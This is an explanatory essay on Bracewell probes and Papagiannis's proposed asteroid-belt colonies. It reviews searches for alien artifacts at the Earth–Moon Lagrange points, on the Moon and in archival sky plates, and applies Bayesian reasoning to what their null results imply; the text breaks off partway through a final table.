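# Bracewell probes, searches for alien artifacts in the Solar System, and what finding nothing shows

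## What Bracewell and Papagiannis proposed

A Bracewell probe is an automated messenger that an alien civilization sends to another star system to wait for a technological civilization and talk to it. It is named after Ronald Bracewell (1921–2007), an Australian-born radio astronomer at Stanford University, who suggested in 1960 that such a probe might already be in the Solar System. In 1978 Michael Papagiannis, an astronomer at Boston University, suggested that whole colonies of aliens might be living in the asteroid belt without our having noticed.

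An artifact is any object made by alien technology, whether or not it still works. Looking for such objects is called SETA, the search for extraterrestrial artifacts, to distinguish it from listening for radio signals from other stars. A null result means that a search found nothing. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe (after the mathematician John von Neumann), builds copies of itself from local material and sends them to further stars. Bracewell's probes could not do this, as a 2026 essay on the website Centauri Dreams points out. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations would have spread through the Galaxy and the lack of any sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly raised it over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 by asking where everybody was.

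### Why send a probe at all

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested that advanced societies might be beaming radio signals at us at 1,420 megahertz. The astronomer Frank Drake then built equipment to listen for such signals from two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, each 11 or 12 light years away. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, published in *Nature*, Bracewell (1960) questioned whether a civilization would be that close. Unless "superior communities" (Bracewell's term for civilizations with better technology than ours) are extremely common, the nearest one is probably more than 100 light years away. Bracewell assumed that about 1,000 stars within 100 light years might support life.

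We would not know which of the 1,000 stars to listen to. The other civilization would not know which of the 1,000 stars around it to target, so it would have to transmit to all of them. Drake had estimated that a signal needs at least a megawatt to span 10 light years. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so reaching 100 light years with the same antennas would take 100 megawatts. A thousand such transmitters would draw 100,000 megawatts, and they would have to run for many years. For most of Earth's history, nobody here could have heard them. Bracewell thought it unlikely that a civilization would keep this up.

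Bracewell thought a thousand modest probes would be a better use of the effort. Each would orbit one of the candidate stars in the habitable zone, where temperatures suit life. It would have armour against meteorites and radiation, draw its power from the star, and carry a durable radio transmitter to attract the attention of any technological civilization that arose nearby. The signal from a transmitter as far from us as the Sun would be about 40 trillion times stronger than the signal from the same transmitter at 100 light years. We also wouldn't have to guess the right star or wavelength, since the probe could take care of both.

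Bracewell therefore concluded that we might do better to examine our own Solar System than to listen to stars one at a time, because anything able to reach us would be here, whichever star it came from. He expected only the nearest community to be trying to contact us. The older communities had probably linked up long ago into a Galaxy-wide chain of communication and would avoid duplicating each other's searches. They would have long experience of bringing new members into the chain, and we would be one more.

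The simplest probe would only listen for artificial radio and report home. Bracewell noted that if one had detected radio from Earth, its report could have been on its way for several decades, with a more sophisticated mission to follow. But sending objects between stars is slow, and information is worth more than the object that carries it. It would make sense to give the first probe a large store of information and a complex computer so that it could hold a conversation without waiting for instructions.

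To make contact, the probe would need a wavelength that gets through the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere) and that someone on the ground is sure to be using. It could meet both requirements by listening for our transmissions and sending them back on the same wavelength. We would hear what seemed to be echoes of our own signals, delayed by seconds or minutes. To show that we had noticed, we would send the echo back to the probe. It would then run tests to rule out an accident and to measure the sensitivity and bandwidth of our receivers. After that it would begin its message, pausing now and then to check that it had not set below our horizon. Bracewell guessed that the message might open with a television image of a constellation, and that the probe could learn our language from a pictorial dictionary.

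### What the numbers imply

Whether any of this is likely depends on how far away the nearest superior community is, which Bracewell tied to how long such communities last. His calculation starts from the 10 billion stars, about 5 percent of the Galaxy's total, that astronomers could not then rule out as unsuitable for life.

If the Galaxy holds 10 million superior communities, one likely star in 1,000 has one. To find the nearest, we would have to search about 1,000 likely stars, which in Bracewell's model means going out 100 light years.

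The lifetime comes from assuming a steady state, in which new communities appear as fast as old ones die. Say that a likely star takes 5 billion years on average to produce a community, which then lasts L years. The fraction of likely stars that have a community at any moment is then roughly

L ÷ 5 billion.

If that fraction is one in 1,000, L is 5 million years, which leaves plenty of time for exploration. A probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross 100 light years in 10,000 years, or 0.2 percent of its makers' expected lifetime.

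If there are only 1,000 superior communities, one likely star in 10 million has one, the nearest is about 2,000 light years away, and L falls to 500 years. That is too short for interstellar traffic. Even a radio message would take about 2,000 years to arrive, and by then the average sender would have been gone for 1,500 years.

These figures are rough. Bracewell warned that the curve relating distance to the number of stars was good only to within a factor of ten, and there was no evidence of intelligent life elsewhere from which to estimate the number of communities. L is also an average, so even in the emptier Galaxy, where two communities would collapse each year, a few might have become nearly permanent, and some of those might by chance be close enough together to be in contact. Such an old association might look for us by means we cannot guess. Or it might have lost interest in young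 societies, which usually collapse before anyone can reach them, though Bracewell thought the chance of reaching one near its peak could be a strong incentive.

Bracewell also wrote that if a few years of careful attention turned up no sign of a probe, "radio or other", we would have to admit that the nearest superior community may be too far away to be confident of reaching us. This would suggest that the nearest community is farther off and, by the steady-state argument, that communities have shorter lifetimes, but a Galaxy with a thousand civilizations would produce the same silence. The inference also assumes a working probe designed to attract attention. A few quiet years would be much weaker evidence against a probe that broke down a million years ago or was built to stay silent.

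### The delayed echoes

In 1927 Jørgen Hals, an amateur radio operator, heard echoes of a Dutch shortwave station. He told two physicists, Carl Størmer in Norway and Balthasar van der Pol in the Netherlands, who both published reports in *Nature* in 1928. Bracewell considered the echoes a possible sign of a probe, because a probe repeating our signals would sound like them and nobody had ever explained them.

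The echoes are odd because of their delays. A radio wave circles the Earth in about a seventh of a second. An echo that comes back after ten seconds has gone round some 75 times, returned from something 1.5 million kilometres away (about four times as far as the Moon), or been held up somewhere along its path.

In the 1970s the Scottish writer Duncan Lunan went well beyond Bracewell's remark. He plotted the delays of a series of echoes from 1928 against the order in which they arrived, and read the dots as a star map of the constellation Boötes, sent by a probe from the star Epsilon Boötis. The reading was controversial from the start, and Centauri Dreams describes it as since refuted, although Lunan went on investigating. It also fits awkwardly with Bracewell's procedure, because Lunan's probe would have put its message into the delays before anyone had answered, whereas Bracewell's probe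 uses the echo only as a call sign and holds its message until we reply.

Physicists now prefer natural explanations, mostly that the charged gas around the Earth traps or slows the radio wave before releasing it. None has settled the matter, and Centauri Dreams still calls the echoes enigmatic. That gives little support to a probe, since an unexplained echo is roughly what we should expect from a poorly understood ionosphere too. Bracewell's procedure offers a way to tell the two apart, by sending the echo back and seeing whether anything more than another echo returns.

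### Colonies in the asteroid belt

Unlike Bracewell, Papagiannis pictured the aliens coming themselves. Papagiannis (1978), in *Are We all Alone, or could They be in the Asteroid Belt?*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, started from the claims that life tends to expand into all the space available to it, that advanced civilizations should find interstellar travel relatively easy, and that once they start travelling they will fill the Galaxy in a time that is short compared with its age. Papagiannis (1985), in *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System*, imagined self-sufficient space colonies crossing between stars at 1 to 5 percent of the speed of light over many generations, and cited an estimate that they could settle the whole Galaxy, which is around 10 billion years old, in about 10 million years.

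The result is a dilemma. Either the Galaxy is teeming with intelligent life, in which case somebody colonized the Solar System hundreds of millions of years ago, or the Solar System has no other inhabitants and most probably the rest of the Galaxy has none either. Others had already argued from the absence of aliens on Earth to an empty Galaxy, Michael Hart most prominently in 1975. Papagiannis thought this premature, because nobody had checked. People assumed that aliens living here would have contacted us, or that we would at least have become aware of them, and neither has to be true. (Papagiannis found no convincing proof in UFO reports, while allowing that a few might deserve another look.)

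Papagiannis suggested that alien colonists might be living in the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. After centuries in artificial habitats, they would probably go on living in them. They would want sunlight for energy and raw materials, preferably from small bodies with weak gravity, and the belt offers both. Pioneer 10 and 11 had found hardly more small particles there than elsewhere, which eased astronomers' earlier worry that debris would make the belt too dangerous for a permanent station. The belt also has nearly empty lanes, the Kirkwood gaps, where a ship could stay almost indefinitely if it used its engines to counter Jupiter's pull. Papagiannis also wondered whether alien mining had helped to break up the asteroids.

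Papagiannis proposed inhabited settlements 1 to 10 kilometres across, not probes. He kept to this idea for years, writing of "space habitats" in *The importance of exploring the asteroid belt* (1983) and of colonies and materials processing plants in the 1985 paper. A colony of that size would be far bigger than anything in Bracewell's paper, but it would still be hard to pick out because from Earth it would look like another small asteroid on an ordinary orbit. By 1985 astronomers had catalogued nearly 3,200 asteroids, the smallest a kilometre or two wide, and knew there must be many thousands more.

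Unlike Bracewell's probe, the colonists also had a reason to keep quiet. After millions of years near a planet with nobody worth contacting, they had seen aeroplanes, radio, nuclear bombs and spacecraft appear within about 50 years. Papagiannis suggested that they were confused and were putting off a decision about whether to help us or crush us. His theory therefore predicts the silence that would count against a Bracewell probe, and only a search of the belt could test it.

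Papagiannis argued in 1978 that if the asteroid belt turned out to be empty, we would most likely be alone in the Galaxy. Bracewell drew a far weaker conclusion from the same kind of failure, because Bracewell assumed that civilizations had a limited reach, while Papagiannis assumed that they went everywhere. In 1985 Drake described the Fermi paradox as a conflict between two hypotheses, that there should be many civilizations older than ours and that interstellar colonization is inevitable. Giving up either one removes the conflict. By then Papagiannis was also listing alternatives: interstellar travel may be too expensive or too hazardous, or colonization may advance so slowly that it has not yet covered the Galaxy. In either case we would find an empty asteroid belt, no matter how many civilizations stayed at home.

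### The infrared search

The 1978 paper proposed three tests. Radio telescopes might pick up leakage from the colonies' transmissions. Infrared telescopes might find an object too warm for its distance from the Sun. Missions to the belt could listen for transmissions at close range and perhaps send back photographs.

Papagiannis took up the infrared test. A bare rock in the middle of the belt settles at about 166 kelvin (−107 °C), the temperature at which it radiates as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun. A colony that generates its own power must radiate that heat as well, but the effect on its temperature can be small. A dark body one kilometre across absorbs roughly 140 megawatts of sunlight in the belt. A colony of that size would need to generate another 140 megawatts to double its heat output, and its surface would warm by only about a fifth, because heat output rises with the fourth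 power of temperature. A colony that ran only on the sunlight it absorbed would give off no extra heat overall, and could stand out only by concentrating its heat in a few hot spots. The test therefore works much better for the colonies Papagiannis described in 1985, which used nuclear fusion, than for the solar-powered ones he described in 1978.

Papagiannis planned to use data from IRAS, the Infrared Astronomy Satellite, which operated from January to November 1983 with a 57-centimetre telescope cooled by liquid helium. It scanned about 95 percent of the sky at least twice, in bands centred on 12, 25, 60 and 100 microns. Objects that shifted position between scans hours or weeks apart were probably in the Solar System, and a working group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which included Papagiannis, was compiling a catalogue of them. Papagiannis expected it to have more than 10,000 entries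 by the end of 1985 and planned to start searching it early in 1986 for objects considerably warmer than their distance from the Sun would explain. But the filters that separated asteroids from stars and galaxies relied partly on infrared spectra, so they could have removed the anomalous objects Papagiannis wanted to find. If they had, Papagiannis would have to go back to the larger, less processed data.

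It is unclear how far the search got. In a review of past and planned searches in *Bioastronomy*, Papagiannis (1989) wrote that he "undertook" it using the IRAS data, but he gave no result and cited only the 1985 plan. An archive of searches from 1960 to about 2000, on a site run by the SETI Institute (2018), has no entry for it, though it lists other infrared work. The archive also lists the telescope searches by Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes for objects near the Earth and Moon, which Tarter (1985) also describes in *SETI Observations Worldwide*. In 2004, Gregory Matloff's *A Proposed Infrared Search for Artificial Kuiper Belt Objects*, which proposed searching the icy bodies beyond Neptune, still described the asteroid survey as something Papagiannis "has suggested". Papagiannis most likely started the work but never published a result. Without a published result, the search can't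 count as evidence against colonies in the asteroid belt.

Papagiannis eventually wrote about probes in a chapter for the second edition of *Extraterrestrials: Where Are They?* (1995), though the chapter does not mention the infrared search. He assumed that automated probes would travel at about 1 percent of the speed of light and run on nuclear fusion, which would produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, as a by-product. Tritium emits radio waves at 1,516.7 megahertz and half of it decays in about 12 years, so any we detected in the Solar System would have been produced recently. Papagiannis recommended looking for it around the Earth and the Sun. This search could reveal a probe only if its reactor was running.

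## What the searches could and could not have seen

Bracewell's probe could be anywhere in the Sun's habitable zone, which is far too much space to search. In 1979 and again in 1981–82, Robert Freitas, an independent researcher in California, and Francisco Valdes, an astronomer then at Berkeley, searched places near the Earth where a probe could stay for millions of years on little or no fuel. They found nothing. How much that rules out depends on how small and dark an object they could have photographed and how much of the sky they covered.

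### Where a probe might park

When one large body orbits another, a small object can keep pace with both at five places called Lagrange points. In the Earth–Moon system, L1 and L2 lie on the line through the Earth and Moon, on the near and far sides of the Moon, and L3 lies on the opposite side of the Earth. L4 and L5 are on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the Moon and 60 degrees behind it. An object at L1, L2 or L3 drifts away unless it uses its engines. Objects can stay near L4 and L5 without engines, and the asteroids known as Trojans have collected around the equivalent points on Jupiter's orbit.

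The Sun's gravity disturbs objects at the Earth-Moon L4 and L5 points. In a 1970 simulation, an object released at L4 swung widely, passed close to the Moon and left the system after 579 days. But in the late 1960s several researchers had found large stable orbits around L4 and L5, each about 300,000 kilometres long and 150,000 wide. An object completes an orbit in one cycle of the Moon's phases, and only two positions on each orbit, on opposite sides, are stable. An astronomer can therefore calculate where to point a telescope on any given night.

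Freitas and Valdes (1980), in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, gave several reasons why a probe might use these orbits. The orbits should stay stable over geological time, and most planetary systems a probe might visit should have similar ones. They might also be natural meeting places, like the obvious radio frequencies on which some SETI researchers expect aliens to transmit.

### How big it would be

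To work out how large an object to look for, Freitas and Valdes (1985), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)*, assumed a probe that had come to study life and would therefore watch the Earth from nearby. They derived its size from the telescope and antenna it would need and the meteoroids it would have to survive.

To recognise intelligent activity on the ground, the probe would have to make out details about 10 metres across. The telescope this takes has a width of

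1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ size of the detail.

For visible light, that is about 5 metres from 70,000 kilometres away and 26 metres from the Moon's distance. Freitas and Valdes gave a range of 3 to 30 metres.

Bigger probes survive meteoroids for longer. A bigger probe is a bigger target, so in a given time it will be hit by a heavier meteoroid, but the impact needed to shatter it grows slightly faster with size than the worst impact it is likely to suffer. Because the advantage is slight, a probe has to be much bigger to last longer. Freitas calculated that a probe without defences would have to be at least 0.2 metres across to last 100,000 years, and 20 metres to last a million. The antenna for reporting home could be anything from a centimetre to 30 metres across, depending on how tightly it focused the beam.

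From these ranges Freitas chose a limiting artifact 1 to 10 metres across with an albedo of about 0.1, meaning it reflects about a tenth of the light falling on it, as many asteroids do. The choice was partly a judgement, because Bracewell's simplest probe only listened for radio and would need no telescope, and a probe that could repair itself could be smaller than the meteoroid calculation suggests.

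Freitas and Valdes were also looking for a probe whose makers did not care whether we found it. They reasoned that a probe seeking contact would already have made itself known, and that one built to hide would escape detection. The one exception they allowed was a probe that stays silent until we are advanced enough to find it.

### The 1979 search

In August and September 1979 Freitas and Valdes photographed L4, L5 and the stable positions around them with a 30-inch (76-centimetre) telescope at Leuschner Observatory in California. They drove the telescope along the path that a parked object would follow, so that its light would build up in one spot while the stars trailed. Without this correction they would have lost one or two magnitudes of sensitivity. (Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A higher number means a fainter object, and five magnitudes are a factor of 100.)

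Each photograph combined two ten-minute exposures, with the telescope moved slightly between them. A real object would leave two matching dots a known distance apart, which made it easier to reject flaws in the photographic emulsion. The observers took 90 photographs, including nine of a star cluster to measure their detection limit, which was about magnitude 14. They concluded that nothing as large as Skylab, an American space station about 25 metres long, occupied any of these positions, unless it was darker than the Moon.

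We can check that size with two standard formulas for asteroids:

D = (1329 ÷ √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

V ≈ H + 5 log₁₀(r × Δ)

D is the diameter in kilometres and V is the magnitude seen from Earth. r and Δ are the object's distances from the Sun and the Earth in astronomical units, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. H is the magnitude the object would have if it were fully lit and one unit from both the Sun and the Earth. *Looking for Lurkers* (Benford 2019) lists the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa with a magnitude of 24.3, an albedo of 0.25 and a diameter of 40 metres. The first formula gives 37 metres.

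At the Moon's distance, r is 1 and Δ is 0.00257, so H is about V + 12.95. An object of magnitude 14 with an albedo of 0.1 would then be about 17 metres across. The 1979 search would therefore have missed the limiting artifact. It could have detected a 10-metre probe only if the probe reflected about three times as much light as Freitas assumed.

Freitas and Valdes called their search preliminary and incomplete. They covered only about 6 degrees along the orbit around each predicted position, in photographs spaced about 2 degrees apart.

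### The 1981–82 search

The second search was much better. In *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points*, Valdes and Freitas (1983) used a 61-centimetre Schmidt telescope, which photographs a wide field of sky at once, at Kitt Peak in Arizona. They took 137 plates in three runs between February 1981 and March 1982. The plates covered the full extent of the orbits around L4 and L5, in a band 5 degrees wide, as well as L3, the area around the Moon, and Sun–Earth L2, which is 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth on the side away from the Sun.

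Valdes and Freitas each examined every plate under a microscope, again looking for double images. They eliminated most candidates as emulsion defects and the rest by checking overlapping plates. The Sun–Earth L2 plates showed numerous ordinary asteroids, so the method could find moving objects. Valdes and Freitas also tried software on six important plates. It found most of the fake pairs they had planted, but only one plate had few enough stars for the software to be useful.

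This table compares the sizes the observers gave, which assume an object as reflective as the Moon, with sizes calculated from the formulas at an albedo of 0.1.

| Region | Limiting magnitude | Observers' size | Size at albedo 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 and L5, 1979 | 14 | Skylab or larger | 17 m |
| L3, L4 and L5, 1981–82 | 17–19 | 1–3 m | 2–4 m |
| Near the Moon, object almost still against the stars | 12–18 | 3–30 m | 3–43 m |
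| Near the Moon, object moving with the Moon | 10–16 | about 6–60 m | 7–108 m |
| Sun–Earth L2 | 14–16 | 20–40 m | 27–67 m |

At L3, L4 and L5, the search could have found most limiting artifacts, though not the smallest. Near the Moon, glare and the target's motion made it much less sensitive.

The figures for Sun–Earth L2 are uncertain. The 1983 paper gives magnitude 14 to 16, both in its abstract and in its results, but the 1985 review of the same search gives 17 to 19, or 4 to 10 metres. The difference decides whether the search could have found a 10-metre probe there at all. The 1983 figures are more believable. The telescope followed the stars during those exposures, so an object at L2 could have smeared into a fainter streak, and the 1985 figures match the ones for L3, L4 and L5, which suggests a copying error. (The online copies of both papers come from earlier drafts, so the printed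 versions may differ.)

The coverage also had gaps. According to the 1985 review, objects around L4 and L5 might stray 35,000 kilometres above or below the plane of the Moon's orbit, or about 5 degrees as seen from Earth, but the plates reached only 2.5 degrees either way. The search was also sensitive only to a limited range of speeds. The plates covered only about half of the space in which a probe could orbit the Moon.

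The largest gap was around the Earth. Freitas and Valdes thought a probe could orbit safely from about 70,000 kilometres up, beyond the worst of the radiation belts, to 326,000 kilometres, where orbits become unstable. The best earlier search, which Clyde Tombaugh led in the 1950s, had examined at most 10 percent of this region to any useful depth.

### How much was left in 1985

Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, estimated that at least 99.999 percent of the Solar System's space had not been searched for artifacts of 1 to 10 metres. A sphere reaching beyond Pluto holds about 260,000 cubic astronomical units, and Freitas thought that existing surveys would miss such an object if it were more than 0.01 to 1 unit from Earth. The upper end of that range was generous. By the formulas above, a telescope reaching magnitude 24, then the best available from the ground, could not detect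 a 10-metre probe beyond about 0.13 units.

But the percentage weights every cubic kilometre equally, and most of the volume is in the outer Solar System. Freitas's reasons for searching near the Earth imply that some places are much more likely than others to hold an artifact.

Freitas also estimated that 99.96 percent of the Solar System's surface area was unexamined at a resolution of 1 to 10 metres. The examined part included less than 10 percent of the Earth, 1 percent of the Moon and 0.1 percent of Mars. But his total of 130 billion square kilometres only makes sense if it includes the giant planets, which account for about 120 billion and have no solid surface for a probe to rest on. Counting only solid surfaces, roughly 97 percent was unexamined, and nearly all of the examined area was on Earth.

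Probes quickly become harder to detect with distance. In the asteroid belt, 2.7 astronomical units from the Sun and 1.7 from the Earth, a 10-metre probe would have a magnitude of about 31, more than 100,000 times fainter than an object of magnitude 18. One of Papagiannis's colonies, a kilometre across, would have a magnitude of about 21. A large survey telescope could detect it, but Freitas noted that it would look like a natural object.

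Astronomers have catalogued well over a million asteroids, but an asteroid's position and brightness are not enough to tell whether it is artificial. Benford argues for starting with the asteroids that share the Earth's orbit around the Sun, because they would give a probe raw materials, an anchor and somewhere to hide. Haqq-Misra, Ashtari and colleagues (2022) noted in *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* that no planetary radar had yet examined any of these asteroids.

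### The Moon in close-up

The biggest improvement since 1985 has been on the Moon. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken more than 2 million images since it reached the Moon in 2009, many showing details of 0.5 to 2 metres. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that ruling out 10-metre structures requires images with pixels no more than 3 metres across, so many of the orbiter's images are sharp enough.

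*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) concludes that the Earth and Moon are mapped well enough to rule out artifacts on their surfaces. That goes too far, because no person has looked at the vast majority of the pictures, according to the 2022 report, which Benford co-authored. In 2019, however, Benford had written that teams of people were examining the pictures carefully.

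Software may be able to search lunar images for artifacts. In *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies*, Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 52 million patches of the lunar surface, each about 32 metres square. The model learns what ordinary ground looks like and then redraws each patch. The less the redrawn patch matches the original, the higher its "anomaly score". The model gave high scores to most patches containing known spacecraft, including the Apollo landers. It also picked out two sites that amateurs had flagged as strange, which turned out to be a rock outcrop and some boulders.

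So far this is a test of the method. The model was about three times as precise as random selection, but collapsed lava tubes scored higher than spacecraft, partly because things that fill a patch score higher. A 2-metre probe would cover about 0.4 percent of a patch. Kelahan and colleagues have not yet searched the whole Moon, and a photograph cannot show a buried object. *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026) reports that nobody has found even a candidate artifact on any surface beyond Earth.

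### Looking in the Earth's shadow

Searching near the Earth has become harder since the 1980s because thousands of satellites and millions of pieces of debris glint in the sunlight. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, avoided most of these glints by looking inside the Earth's shadow. A satellite there has no direct sunlight to reflect, so a flash must come from something that emits its own light or from beyond the shadow.

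The researchers used images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California. One set, with about 43 hours of exposures, contained 262 brief flashes in the Earth's shadow. Nearly all the candidates they followed up were known asteroids or false detections. One uncatalogued object moved several times faster than a typical asteroid in the belt. It may have been an asteroid closer to the Earth, but they could not follow it further because its next predicted position fell in a gap between the camera's detectors. A larger automated search, of about 224,000 images, found none of the lines of flashes that a spinning or blinking object would produce, though it left thousands of other detections for later study.

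This search could find only a probe that was giving off light, while the Freitas–Valdes searches could find a dead probe as easily as a working one.

### Flashes from before Sputnik

Another way to avoid satellites is to use photographs taken before any were launched. From 1949, astronomers at Palomar Observatory in California photographed the sky on glass plates, exposing each for about 50 minutes. Beatriz Villarroel, an astronomer in Stockholm, and colleagues have collected 107,875 star-like spots from plates taken before the first satellite, Sputnik, was launched in October 1957. The spots match no star in the main modern catalogues, and Villarroel's team thinks some are sunlight glinting off unknown objects in orbit.

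If so, there should be fewer spots in the Earth's shadow. Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, report a shortfall of about 30 percent, which they put at 7.6 standard deviations from chance. They estimate that about a third of the spots are reflections and that up to two thirds may be false. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) also finds a shortfall, with 0.46 percent of the spots in shadow against an expected 0.78 percent. But it uses the same catalogue, so any faults in the catalogue would affect both results.

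Watters, who had worked with Villarroel on the shadow search, became the leading critic. Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, found no shortfall in a smaller, more strictly filtered set of spots. They also found that spots become more common towards the edges and corners of the plates, which points to defects. Villarroel and colleagues replied that the smaller set had too few spots to test the claim, because even a real shortfall would show up there at only about 1.6 standard deviations.

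That fairly answers the first version of the critique, but a June 2026 revision, accepted by the *Publications of the Astronomical Society of Australia*, raises a more serious problem. The shadow test assumes that the background spots are scattered evenly and at random. Watters and colleagues found that the spots come in clusters and strips with empty areas between them, so one region can easily have far fewer than average by chance. Once they allowed for this, the shortfall was no longer significant. The dispute isn't over, because they tested closely related sets of spots rather than the exact one that Villarroel's team used.

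Examining the plates has not settled the question either. *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (Yang and Villarroel, 2026) describes an inspection of a 1950 plate with nine spots close together. All nine are on the original glass, which rules out a scanning error. They are sharper than the stars, as very brief flashes might be, but the person who examined the plate thought they were probably emulsion defects. Yang and Villarroel concluded that microscopy could not distinguish flashes from defects. Astronomers had the same difficulty when they searched old plates for flashes from gamma-ray bursts for two decades without confirming one.

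The best evidence that some spots are real comes from *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (Busko, 2026). Telescopes can give stars away from the centre of the image a comet-like shape, and Busko found the same distortion in the spots. A plate defect should not have it, which suggests that light came through the telescope. As Busko acknowledges, this does not show what produced the light.

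If the objects were in high, stable orbits in the 1950s, many should still be there. Benford notes that optical telescopes and radar can observe objects in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and that everything seen there so far is ours. Villarroel's team replies that alien objects would now be hard to pick out among human debris. The 2025 shadow paper suggests taking spectra of the reddest objects that have no known owner and looking for unfamiliar materials, because radiation and dust gradually redden metal in space.

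## How far finding nothing lowers the probability of probes

Finding nothing counts against a hypothesis to the degree that the hypothesis made a find likely. A working probe of Bracewell's kind would have answered our radio transmissions, so the silence is evidence against one. We could not see a dead one-metre probe beyond Neptune, so not having seen one doesn't change the probability that one is there. The popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds only in cases like this, where the search had no chance of finding anything.

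Before a search, our probability that a probe exists is the average of what it would be after a find and what it would be after a null result, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if a find would raise the probability, a null result must lower it, if only slightly.

Some philosophers hold that absence counts as evidence only when we strongly expected to find something. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the Earth's distant past seldom have such expectations and reason from absences anyway. Brewer thinks this is justified because it helps them investigate the assumptions surrounding a hypothesis. The graded rule above has no threshold, so even a poor search that finds nothing is weak evidence. But Brewer's point about assumptions applies to probes too, since most disputes about a null result are about where a probe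 would park or how much light it would reflect.

### The formula

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how much a null result should lower the probability of probes. Their calculation uses two numbers. The prior odds, Θ, are the probability, before the search, that no probe is present divided by the probability that one is. The coverage, f, is the fraction of possible hiding places searched well enough to find a probe there.

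If there is no probe, the search is certain to find nothing. If there is one, and it is equally likely to be in any of the hiding places, the search misses it with probability 1 − f. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

probability that no probe is present = Θ ÷ (Θ + 1 − f).

If half of 1,000 solar systems contain a probe (so Θ is 1) and a search covers half the hiding places in each system, it finds nothing in the 500 systems without a probe and in 250 of those with one. Of the 750 systems where the search finds nothing, 500 have no probe, so the probability that no probe is present is 0.67. If the search covers only a thousandth of the hiding places, that probability is 0.5003. If the images are too coarse to show an object the size of a probe, f is zero however much of the sky they cover, and the probability stays at 0.5.

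Whatever the starting odds that a probe is present, a null result multiplies them by 1 − f, where f is the search's coverage. People who agree on the coverage can therefore still disagree about whether a probe is present. With a coverage of 0.5, someone who was 90 percent sure of a probe should drop to 82 percent, and someone who gave it one chance in 1,000 should drop to about one in 2,000.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimated how thoroughly several places had been searched by 2011, assuming even odds that each held a probe. The last column of this table applies the formula to their estimates.

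| Place | Coverage in 2011 | Their probability of no probe | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1.0 | at least about 0.75 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Moon | up to 0.5 | up to 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Mars | up to 0.1 | about 0.5 or lower | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Earth–Moon Lagrange points, asteroid belt, Kuiper belt | 0.001 or less | "almost no confidence" | 0.50 |

The "or lower" for Mars must be a mistake, because finding nothing there can't reduce the probability that Mars is empty below its starting value. The 0.50 in the bottom row is the starting assumption, which the searches had hardly changed. The coverage given for the Lagrange points also looks too low, since the 1981–82 photographs could have shown most objects of 1 to 10 metres in the areas they covered around L4 and L5.

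Coverage is a matter of judgement, even for the Earth. Freitas put it below 0.1 in 1985. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu put it at 0.7 or more because people live almost everywhere and would have noticed a probe, though they admitted that this might not hold for oceans, caves and jungles. *Information Gain as a Tool for Assessing Biosignature Missions* (Fields, Gupta and Sandora, 2023) used one third because the oceans hide most of the surface. Starting from even odds, the probability that the Earth has no probe is about 0.53, at least 0.77 and 0.60 respectively.

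Giving each place even odds can also have the unintended effect of making a probe somewhere almost certain before any search. Fields and colleagues start with a probability of 0.5 that each of 11 planets, moons and other bodies has probes. If the 11 are independent, the starting probability that at least one of them has a probe is 99.95 percent.

It makes more sense to set odds for the whole Solar System and then divide the probability among the places where a probe might be. To get f, we multiply the chance that a probe would be in each place by the chance that we would have found it there, and add the results. Suppose a probe had a one in five chance of being near L4 or L5, and the 1981–82 search had an even chance of finding it there. That search alone would give an f of 0.1, and finding nothing would lower the probability of a probe from 0.50 to 0.47. If we treated every cubic kilometre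 of the Solar System alike, as Freitas did when he called 99.999 percent of it unsearched, f would be at most 0.00001.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and experts disagree about what it should be. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu thought that the pressure of sunlight would push a probe of 1 to 10 metres away from a Lagrange point unless it had engines. Freitas (1983) calculated in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?* that sunlight would make little difference to anything larger than 0.2 metres.

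### Contact-seeking, hiding and indifferent probes

The chance of finding a probe also depends on whether its makers wanted it found. Freitas divided artifacts into those meant to make contact, those meant to stay hidden, and those whose makers did not care whether they were found. He searched only for the third kind because he assumed that alien technology would be good enough to ensure that the first kind made contact and the second stayed hidden.

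Freitas and Valdes made an exception for probes that wait until we are advanced enough to find them, but they expected that we could find very few of these at any given time. We would already have found any probe that required much less ability than we have, and we couldn't yet find one that required more.

Purely for illustration, we can assume even odds that a probe is present, and that it is equally likely to be seeking contact, hiding or indifferent. We also assume a 0.9 chance that we would have noticed a contact-seeking probe by now, no chance for a hiding one, and a 0.001 chance for an indifferent one.

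| Possibility | Before | Chance of detection | After a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0.50 | – | 0.59 |
| Contact-seeking probe | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
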